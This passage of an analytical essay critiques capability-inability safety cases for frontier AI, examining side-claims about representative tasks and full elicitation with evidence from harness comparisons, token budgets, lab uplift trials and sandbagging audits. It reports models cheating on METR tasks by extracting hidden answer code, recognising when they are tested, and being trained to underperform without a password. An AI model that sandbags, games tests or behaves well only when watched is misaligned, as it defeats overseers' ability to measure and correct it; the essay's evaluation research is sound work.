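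Argument A4 decomposes C4.x into the claims that the tasks are adequate (C5.1) and that the threshold is adequate (C5.2). The ideal evidence for the threshold is an experiment in which technical non-experts and apprentices attempt the tasks with only internet search. Developers can also ask experts to estimate how each group would do, or test how well people can forecast whether a model's results will carry over to new conditions.

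Two defeaters apply at this level. Commercial pressure might lead testers to pick tasks the model does badly (D5.1). The model's abilities may also interact, so that adding up scores within or across suites misses some of what it can do (D5.2). Outside review of the tasks could help with both.

### From tasks to a score

The next step chooses how to run the tasks. The paper describes three set-ups:

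- In a fully automated test, the model works through the tasks with agent software and a program marks the results.
- In an automated test with human oversight, a person can also give hints or adjust the software, and the testers look for the smallest amount of help that lets the model succeed.
- In a human uplift study, which the paper defines as a randomised trial, the testers measure how much the model improves people's performance.

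A developer may need more than one of these set-ups. A trial shows what people achieve by chatting with the model, but an attacker with some technical skill might build an agent that does better than any conversation would. The step from the task suite to several set-ups (C6.1 to C6.n) is best read as a decomposition, although the set-ups are different ways of measuring the same ability, not parts of it.

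A6 then converts a claim about what the model can do in one set-up into a claim about its test result (C7.1). This is a substitution in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, and an evidence incorporation step connects C7.1 to the test report. An independent review (E7.1) supports C7.1 by checking for errors in how the testers ran or interpreted the test. The template separates the measured claim from the useful one, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, so its side-claim C7.x must rule out underelicitation to link the two.

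A7 decomposes C7.x by cause. C8.1 rules out "prosaic" underelicitation, in which the testers try less hard than the attacker foreseeably could. (The paper mislabels this claim C7.1 in one place.) C8.2 rules out sandbagging. To meet the most demanding standard for C8.1, testers improve the prompts, tools and fine-tuning over several rounds on practice tasks, until the model no longer fails for spurious reasons and further work helps little. They also follow public leaderboards to learn what others have achieved with similar models (E8.2), although some people who find improvements have reasons to keep them secret (D8.1).

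Fine-tuning (E8.3) is evidence for both C8.1 and C8.2. It may bring out an ability that prompting missed, and Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could not keep an ability hidden through fine-tuning without a sudden jump in capability. But if the training examples are poor or the training fails to generalise (D8.2), both subclaims lose support. A reader who sees evidence beneath each subclaim could easily overlook that some of it is shared.

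The UK template described sandbagging in 2024 as very unlikely in the models of the time, and as less relevant to a case about misuse. That judgement needs revisiting. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in a test, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model has to recognise a test before it can selectively underperform in it, though it can recognise one without underperforming.

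### Eight side-claims, three of them assumptions

The table lists the side-claim at each level. Block labels marked with an asterisk follow Bloomfield and Rushby's definitions. Goemans and colleagues did not supply these labels. They say only that they rely mainly on decomposition and substitution, and they often describe an argument as "breaking down" a claim.

| Side-claim | Step | What it says | Support in the template |
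|---|---|---|---|
| C1.X | decomposition of total risk | The list includes every major domain, and the risks are still acceptable when added together. | outside assessments and standard hazard analyses (out of scope) |
| C2.x | decomposition of cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks cover every attack that could matter. | none (assumption) |
| C3.x | decomposition of conventional attacks, with a concretion* | The developer has selected the right risk models. | published risk modelling or outside review |
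| C4.x | substitution, with a decomposition* | The tasks and thresholds are adequate for the risk model. | C5.1 and C5.2 |
| C5.x | decomposition of adequacy | The choice of tasks and the thresholds are the only aspects that matter. | none (assumption) |
| C6.x | decomposition* into test set-ups | The set-ups adequately address the risk model. | expert input |
| C7.x | substitution* | The testers did not underelicit the model. | C8.1 and C8.2 |
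| C8.x | decomposition of underelicitation | Prosaic underelicitation and sandbagging are the only key sources. | none (assumption) |

Some attacks are neither conventional nor novel as Goemans and colleagues define the terms. This undermines their reason for leaving C2.x as an assumption, which is that the two kinds of attack are opposites and the claim is therefore logically true. They define a conventional attack as one that uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", and a novel attack as one that uses speculative AI capabilities for "currently unknown methods of attack". Suppose researchers have published a technique that no attacker yet uses because it takes too much tedious work. An attack using it wouldn't be conventional, because the technique isn't currently observed, or novel, because the method is known. A capable model could make such a technique practical.

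The definitions are easy to repair. If "novel" means every attack that isn't conventional, C2.x is true and needs no evidence. But C2.2 then covers more kinds of attack, and only monitoring and withdrawal support it.

Even with the definitions repaired, C2.x omits the second condition for a decomposition, that the parts are safe together. C1.X includes it. If a regulator would accept a 1% yearly chance of a serious attack, conventional and novel attacks at a hypothetical 0.8% each would be acceptable separately but would exceed the limit together. The completeness claim is therefore the only part of C2.x that can reasonably be assumed, and only after the definitions are repaired.

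C5.x is harder to defend because D5.2, a defeater drawn at the same level, already suggests what might be missing. Good tasks and well-measured thresholds don't guarantee a good way of combining the scores. Suppose a model scores just below an apprentice in both suites but finds exactly the kind of flaw it is good at exploiting. Two separate scores would not show this. A developer could add a third subclaim, that the method of combining scores is adequate, and support it with end-to-end tasks like the one in the invented example.

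C8.x fails under the paper's definition of prosaic underelicitation, which covers only what the attacker could *foreseeably* do. For example, GPT-4 Turbo scored far below its ability before Project Naptime gave it a new scaffold. If the original testers could not have foreseen the improvement, they had not underelicited the model in the prosaic sense, and the model had not sandbagged. The template's cautious thresholds would help here, but they support a different claim, that underelicitation was too small to matter.

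Refusals are another possible gap. A model that developers have trained to decline dangerous questions may get a low score without lacking the knowledge or scheming to hide it. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes a clear example. GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI's model for biologists, has the same weights as its general model GPT-6 Astra but a different limit on what it will answer. The two got these results in a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk:

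| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Correct answers, with no credit for refusals | 63.3% | 78.3% |

OpenAI's indicative threshold for high capability on this test is 80%, so both scores would suggest that the model lacks the capability. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training may hide. This raises GPT-Rosalind-6's score to 85.0%, above the threshold. The adjustment deliberately overestimates the model's ability, since some of the refused answers would have been wrong.

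Testers can also remove the refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes biology tests on several variants of OpenAI's next flagship model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards in the model or the surrounding system. Testing that variant suits an inability argument, which has to hold without safeguards. A developer could treat refusals as a form of prosaic underelicitation, since a determined attacker would look for ways around them. In that case C8.x still stands, but the evidence for C8.1 has to include such a test, and the template doesn't require one.

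None of the three assumptions is therefore as safe as its place in the diagram suggests. But Goemans and colleagues drew them as separate nodes and admitted that they had no support, which makes these gaps much easier to find than they would be in an ordinary test report.

### What the template leaves open

The paper presents the template as a proof of concept and says that some of its claims could turn out false in a real case. It calls uncertainty about completeness "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases of this kind, because the systems are opaque and can act in so many ways. It leaves the question of how many risk models and test set-ups are enough to future research.

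They also worry that good human uplift data is scarce, which they say makes any inability case less credible. The template covers neither the volume of attacks nor models that act on their own. It records defeaters but has no systematic way to rank or resolve them.

The template is also limited because every claim in it is either true or false. The AI Security Institute says that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach the threshold, because doubts about the tasks, the threshold and sandbagging then matter more. But the diagram would be the same for a hypothetical model that solved 13 of 40 tasks as for one that solved 4, because both scores support the claim "scores below the apprentice". Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims.

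The institute expected that more capable models would need different arguments, for example that safeguards prevent misuse. Its later publications fit that expectation. The institute's list of safety-case work has four entries after the template:

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | *A sketch of an AI control safety case* |
| February 2025 | *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* |
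| May 2025 | *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* |
| June 2025 | *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* |

Judging by their titles, none of the four is mainly about inability. The list doesn't give their notation, so it is not evidence that the institute kept using CAE after the template. Such arguments can still include inability claims. The AI Security Institute points out that a case based on safeguards against misuse also has to show that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally.

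### Cyber claims in 2026

For the strongest models, the conventional half of the template no longer works. In February 2026, OpenAI first released a model that it treated as High capability in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a broad goal.

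In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had them. The claim that Astra lacked these capabilities therefore became unsupported in August and false in September, which are different values in Clarissa, the prototype tool for Assurance 2.0.

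Some of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a test of writing attack code for known vulnerabilities, on which Astra scored 100%. OpenAI worried that answers might have leaked into the training data, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine. In this test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts then watched it build an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

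C1.1 could still be true of Astra. OpenAI argues that its safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. But OpenAI cannot use C3.1 to support C1.1, because without safeguards a technical non-expert could give such a model a broad goal and let it work.

Anthropic words its claim more carefully in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5: "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." This describes what Anthropic's testers found, and concluding that the model cannot do so would require side-claims about the tasks and the elicitation. The statement is also about *novel* capabilities, so it would not support C3.1. Help Net Security reports that, with its safeguards off, Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%. The models may have memorised some of these vulnerabilities, but a developer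 with such scores would struggle to argue that its model gives a non-expert no real help in finding flaws.

### Capabilities that developers still call absent

Developers continue to claim that models lack dangerous capabilities in other areas. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's assessment of two models from November 2026. OpenAI rates both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It says that GPT-6.2 Astra also reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, but that GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

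Anthropic makes a similar claim about AI research. It says that Opus 5.5 is far from being able to replace its scientists and engineers, and that its internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes Anthropic's later decision that Mythos 5.2 is also below the threshold. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers reasonably close in ability. The AI Security Institute expects confidence in an inability argument to fall in cases like this, where the best estimate is 1.9 and the threshold is 2.

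Anthropic's claim about novel weapons is the closest to the template's argument. It uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help in making known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help in making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and its reasoning compares the model with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that earlier model, published three weeks before, described as its most capable to date. Recast in CAE, the argument has three claims:

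- **Parent claim:** Opus 5.5 does not have CB-2 capabilities.
- **Supporting claim, by concretion:** Opus 5.5 cannot substitute for scarce human expertise.
- **Supporting claim for that, by substitution:** Opus 5.5 still has several of the weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic did not write its argument in this form, so the side-claims below are the ones its steps would need. The last column covers the passage on chemical and biological risks in the card's executive summary.

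| Side-claim | Support in the summary |
|---|---|
| Only a model that can substitute for scarce human expertise has CB-2 capabilities. | none; the summary uses expertise as the standard without defending it |
| A model with these remaining weaknesses cannot substitute for that expertise. | partial; Anthropic says the weaknesses "limit" this ability |
| The weaknesses would also appear in real work on a weapon. | none |
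| Better prompts, tools or training would not remove the weaknesses. | none |

The first side-claim is the most disputed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi objects that Anthropic changed its description of this threshold from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for the scarce expertise of leading specialists. He argues that the new threshold is strictly harder to reach and that Anthropic presumes expertise is the only bottleneck that counts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among its policy changes. A model that could greatly speed up a team that already had an expert would fall below the new threshold but might well have crossed the old one. He is therefore criticizing the concretion, and better test results could not answer his objection.

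The second side-claim has some support, but seems to need more. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 failed to improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, so it may have improved on others. The argument works only if the remaining weaknesses are enough to disqualify a model by themselves. "Limit" is also weaker than "prevent", and the supporting claim in the fragment uses the word "cannot".

Comparing a model with its predecessor creates a further problem if developers do it repeatedly. Each new model may differ only modestly from the one before, yet ten modest differences can add up to a large one. A fixed standard would prevent this. Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November 2026 in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), shows why the standard matters. thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts used the model on difficult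 scientific tasks:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.
- In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in another 14 of 16, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The estimates of time saved suggest substantial uplift, but the feasibility scores suggest that the plans mostly wouldn't work. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. In the template's terms, he is asking for C5.2, a justified threshold. Without one, a reviewer cannot tell whether a feasibility score of 4 would have counted as a warning or another modest improvement.

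The same exercise is also relevant to elicitation, because the teams reported significant operational problems that came partly from the product and its tools, not necessarily from the model. An attacker with better software might avoid some of them. Anthropic also found that the model made subtle but pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new a minor variation on existing work was. Better software seems less likely to fix these errors, so they are stronger evidence for the claim that the model cannot replace an expert. Anthropic could test how much the software mattered by repeating the exercise with the software problems fixed and checking whether the feasibility scores rise.

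## Evidence on representative tasks and full elicitation

A low score supports a capability-absence claim only if the test tasks are representative and the testers fully elicited the model's ability. The invented developer has no evidence for either side-claim, but research from 2025 and 2026 has tested similar ones. A researcher who wants to defeat the side-claim about representative tasks has to find a model that can give dangerous help but cannot do the test tasks. The side-claim about elicitation is easier to defeat, because the researcher needs only one model that scores low with one set of tools and high with another.

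### What a long attack adds to short tasks

Short capture-the-flag tasks, such as the invented developer's 40, test skills in isolation. Real attacks link dozens of steps across many computers, as AISI explains in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

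A long chain of steps is much harder to complete than any single step. If a model completed each of 32 independent steps 95% of the time, it would complete all 32 only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). A model can therefore do well on short tasks and still fail to take over the network, so success on short tasks is weak evidence that it *can* carry out a long attack. An inability argument instead requires that any model able to carry out the long attack would also do well on the short tasks.

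The few results that bear on this second inference support it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that two models, a newer version of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have finished The Last Ones. Both also excelled at AISI's suite of narrower tasks. Six of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the limit on how much text the model could process. But both models are far above the borderline, where the side-claim would be tested hardest. They also worked alone, so their results don't show what a non-expert could do with a weaker model.

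The simulated network is easier to attack than many real ones. It has no active defenders, the model loses nothing by setting off alarms, and it starts with access to the network, so AISI cannot say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The same simplifications make a failure stronger evidence of inability.

A model that fails a long task may still be able to do the later steps. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete a second network, Cooling Tower, which focuses on the technology that controls physical equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment. The invented developer's 60 failures may have a similar explanation. If every attempt stopped at one early step, the log contains no information about the later steps, and a non-expert who got past that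 step with a published guide might find that the model could do the rest. The end-to-end task would then not be representative of what the two can do together. To check, the developer could record how far each attempt got and start some attempts after the step where others stopped.

### A trial with people in a laboratory

A developer can also directly measure how people perform when they work with models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory trial that did this. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attempted five tasks that model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no AI models. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google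 DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The trial lasted 39 four-hour sessions, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completing all three of the core tasks.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
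| Completed the cell-culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too small for a developer to cite its main result as proof that AI models do not help novices, because far fewer people finished than planned. If access to models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have missed the effect about 64% of the time. If models made no difference, it would have found no effect about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. The null result is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely if models have no effect as it is if they double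 the odds (0.95/0.64). Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now give "no effect" a probability of about 60%. By a standard approximation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group to detect a doubling of the odds 80% of the time.

The pooled estimate is more informative, but it also does not favour the claim that the models give no help. An effect larger than 2.62 times is unlikely, but the estimated probability that the models help is 85.5%. Participants with access to models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. A developer who claims only that its model does not give a large amount of help could cite these results, if it first states how much help would be too much.

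Even that claim would cover only the models and people in the trial. The participants had four hours of training in using AI models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image. The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analysing genetic sequences. A more practised user, or a newer model with specialised tools, might do better. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. To apply them to a model from late 2026, a developer would need a further side-claim that the new model helps novices no more than the 2025 models did, which is close to what the safety case is meant to prove.

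The trial counts against the side-claim that a model with expert-level scores on biology tests will greatly help a novice in the laboratory. A developer would need that side-claim to show that its model *has* the dangerous ability. The inability argument's side-claim about representative tasks remains untested, because Hong and colleagues deliberately chose models that scored well on such tests. To test it, researchers would have to give novices a low-scoring model and see whether it helped them.

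The result also bears on the expert estimates that the UK template accepts as support for a threshold. Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Both figures were much too high. These overestimates would lead a developer to overstate the danger in this case, but they give some reason to doubt expert estimates elsewhere.

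### One model under two harnesses

The evidence on elicitation is much stronger. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. It shows how much a score can depend on the harness, or scaffold, that connects the model to the test, although it does not test a dangerous ability. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives Astra's scores under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI built for the purpose.

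| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score under each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from different effort settings. At the same setting, changing the harness added 36 to 80 percentage points. The higher scores also cost less to obtain. Astra's best run cost about $26,000 under the Standard harness and $19,000 under the Provider Adapter.

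Anyone who argued from the Standard score that Astra could not solve such games would have relied on a false side-claim about full elicitation. The Standard harness is still a reasonable test for ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare models from different companies on equal terms by giving each the same simple tools. To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, a developer must test it with the best tools an attacker could get, even if no other model can use them. A developer that relies on public leaderboard scores may therefore know how its model ranks without having evidence that the model lacks the capability.

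The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Only the lower score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison greatly exaggerated the difference between the models. Sol's score also depended on the harness. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described a harness that retained Sol's reasoning and condensed long conversations. With this harness, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got beyond the first.

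### Three readings of one time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

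| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. When a model cheats, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have solved the task without cheating. Anyone who counts the attempt as a failure in an inability argument is treating this missing information as evidence of inability. The side-claim about full elicitation is unsupported for those tasks, because the test didn't get the model to make a proper attempt.

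How to score an attempt in which the model steals the answer depends on the claim. If the claim is about writing software, stealing the answer is not evidence of skill. But if the claim is about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, breaking into the test's hidden files may demonstrate the dangerous ability. A cyber safety case that scored the attempt as a failure would treat a successful exploit as evidence that the model can't exploit vulnerabilities.

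METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. In CAE, this reasoning would be a separate branch with its own side-claim, roughly that a model close to its rivals on many tests does not have one ability far beyond theirs. The confusion over the time horizon neither supports nor defeats that side-claim.

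### Larger budgets for the same task

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and testers usually limit how many tokens a model can process in each attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of raising this limit. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks, covering 12 models in total. The models could submit many answers, and software summarised earlier parts of a long attempt to make room for more work. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit from a typical published value to the one used in the study. Where published limits vary, it starts from the highest.

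| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget | Study's limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert knowledge | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench | command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench | medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

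The gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models that AISI tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. Their scores are therefore only lower bounds, and the side-claim about full elicitation fails for these tasks even at a budget that most testers would consider generous.

In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, the model received automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. An attacker often gets the same information by seeing whether an exploit works. McFadyen and colleagues think such feedback is most realistic where something outside the model can check an answer, such as a computer running code. It would be less realistic when a model gives advice on a problem whose answer nobody can check quickly.

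Larger token budgets need not be expensive for the attacker. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. The non-expert in the invented example has $1,000, which would pay for about 100 such attempts. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. In a hypothetical case from AISI, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. The same rise of 25 percentage points would take the invented model from solving 4 of 40 tasks to solving 14, as many as the apprentice.

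Small token budgets weaken tests of long tasks the most, because tasks that take people longer also tend to take models more tokens. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. When one recent model's budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the cyber tasks it could reliably complete went from those that take a person about 40 minutes to those that take about four hours. A tester who adds a long attack to make the tasks more representative can therefore make elicitation worse unless the tester also raises the token budget.

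A flat curve is better evidence of inability. On The Last Ones, the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving within the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. This supports the side-claim about full elicitation, at least for that harness. But a model whose curve is flat can still improve if it uses its tokens differently. On HealthBench, a larger budget for a single long attempt hardly helped. When McFadyen and colleagues divided the largest budget among ten shorter attempts and counted the best one, the average success rate rose from 50.1% to 78.4%, although an attacker would still need some way to recognise the best attempt.

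### Models that recognise a test

All these results concern testers who gave a model poor tools or too little room to work. Full elicitation also requires that the model was not sandbagging, or selectively underperforming on tests. Developers of leading models can no longer rule out sandbagging by arguing that the model could not tell a test from real use.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 records of real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones.

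These scores may not match how well models would recognise tests in practice. The writing style of the model that produced a real-use record affected the verdicts, although Li and colleagues developed a partial correction. They also asked each model directly, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so they treat the scores as an upper limit, provided the models answered honestly. That condition is hard to rely on here, because a model that hides its other abilities could hide this one too.

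Recognising a test could even raise a model's score, if the model looks for the answers. The findings therefore remove one possible support for the claim that a model was not sandbagging, but they don't defeat it. According to CMS's *New Frontier AI Trends Report released*, a law firm's summary of an AISI publication, models can sometimes sandbag when told to, but AISI had found no evidence of models trying to do so spontaneously.

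Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, is a bigger problem for tests of how a model chooses to behave than for tests of what it can do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable. A model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test, but recognising it doesn't help the model solve a hard problem. A high capability score is therefore still informative, provided that the model didn't cheat. But inability arguments depend on low scores, which are not informative when the model knows it is being tested.

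### Catching a model that holds back

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested whether evaluators could detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not trained to underperform, though some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify the underperforming models and could spend up to 160 hours of staff time studying the models' answers, varying the prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperforming model and wrongly flagging all three of the others. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

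AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports that Taylor and colleagues tried further methods once they knew the answers, for a total of ten. Some looked promising, but there was no strong evidence that any of the additional ones would have changed the outcome. A developer's report that it found no signs of sandbagging is therefore only weak support for the side-claim about elicitation, because a similar search might have missed them.

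Training was much better at removing the underperformance than at detecting it. A single correct example of how to answer a test question restored both underperforming models to their full ability. Training also improved some of the models that had not been holding back, so a rise in score did not prove that a model had been holding back.

This weakness hardly matters for an inability argument, because the developer needs to know what its model can do when it isn't holding back and doesn't have to establish whether it was holding back before. The hypothetical developer could train a copy of its model on a correct solution to a similar task and then run the 40 tasks again. If the model still solved about 4, the side-claim about full elicitation would have some support. If the score rose to 9, even though the model hadn't been holding back, 9 would be the better figure to use, since an attacker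 able to train the model could raise its score in the same way.

In the study, examples from other kinds of task did not restore performance, so the developer needs a correct example of the same kind of task. That is easy to supply for a multiple-choice question but harder for a long attack. The study also used only tests with clear answers, and both underperforming models came from the same base model. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with a trained-in password may be easier to restore than one that underperforms deliberately without having been trained to.

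*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) examines a method from psychology for detecting people who fake an impairment. Guessing gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so someone who gets only 5% right on a long test must know the answers and be avoiding them. When researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured certain positions in the list of options instead of avoiding the correct answer, so scores below chance are not a dependable sign of sandbagging in such models. The method would not help the invented developer, because the chance of guessing a flag is practically zero and no model can score noticeably below that.

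### Why an absence claim needs a date

The invented developer's result of 4 out of 40 tasks solved will not change, but the side-claim above it can become false later. The side-claim concerns any model that *could* lift a non-expert to apprentice level, and what a model could do depends on the tools people have. If someone publishes a better harness in December, a model that could not give this help in June may be able to give it without being retrained. The test score would then no longer support the claim. OpenAI's two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol show how quickly this can happen, since OpenAI described them on 29 July 2026, about a month after METR published its evaluation of the model on 26 June.

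A developer can cause a similar problem by changing a model without changing its name. After AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, Anthropic gave AISI a newer version, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. Anyone who cited AISI's first result for the newer version would be relying on a false side-claim about provenance, even though the later results did not show that the first result was wrong or that AISI's elicitation had been poor.

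Falling token prices can weaken an absence claim even if the model and its tools stay the same. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI's hypothetical rise from 5% to 30% is about 5.4 points per doubling, or about two of the invented developer's 40 tasks. For an attacker limited by money, halving the price of tokens doubles the budget. The invented model is ten tasks behind the apprentice, so at that rate it would match the apprentice after a little under five halvings. People can also learn to use a model better, as Hong and colleagues expect novices to do.

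The developer should therefore put a date in the side-claim itself:

*Any model that could lift a technical non-expert to apprentice level, with the tools and prices available on 1 March, would have scored at least 14 of 40 in this test.*

The top claim then needs the same date, since a side-claim about March cannot support a claim about September. A date makes the limit honest, but somebody still has to notice when circumstances change. The invented developer could name the events that would require a review:

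- Someone publishes a harness that lets a similar model solve at least five more tasks of this kind.
- The developer changes the model or starts letting customers fine-tune it.
- The price of running the model falls by half.
- A non-expert uses the model to do something that the claim rules out.

The threshold of five tasks is half the invented model's margin, which leaves time to run new tests before the margin disappears. In CAE, the developer can write each trigger in advance as a defeater and attach it to the step when the event happens. The UK template already asks for monitoring and revision, but only for novel attacks. The conventional half also needs monitoring and revision, because the template relies on full elicitation there.

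Triggers work only for changes that people hear about, so the claim also needs an expiry date. To choose that date, the developer could retest one of its older models every few months with the latest public tools and measure how fast the score rises.

Reviewing a claim is useful only if the developer can still withdraw the model. A claim about a downloadable model has to stay true for as long as people can use their copies, so the developer needs a margin large enough to cover years of better tools and lower prices.

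## How much confidence survives the side-claims

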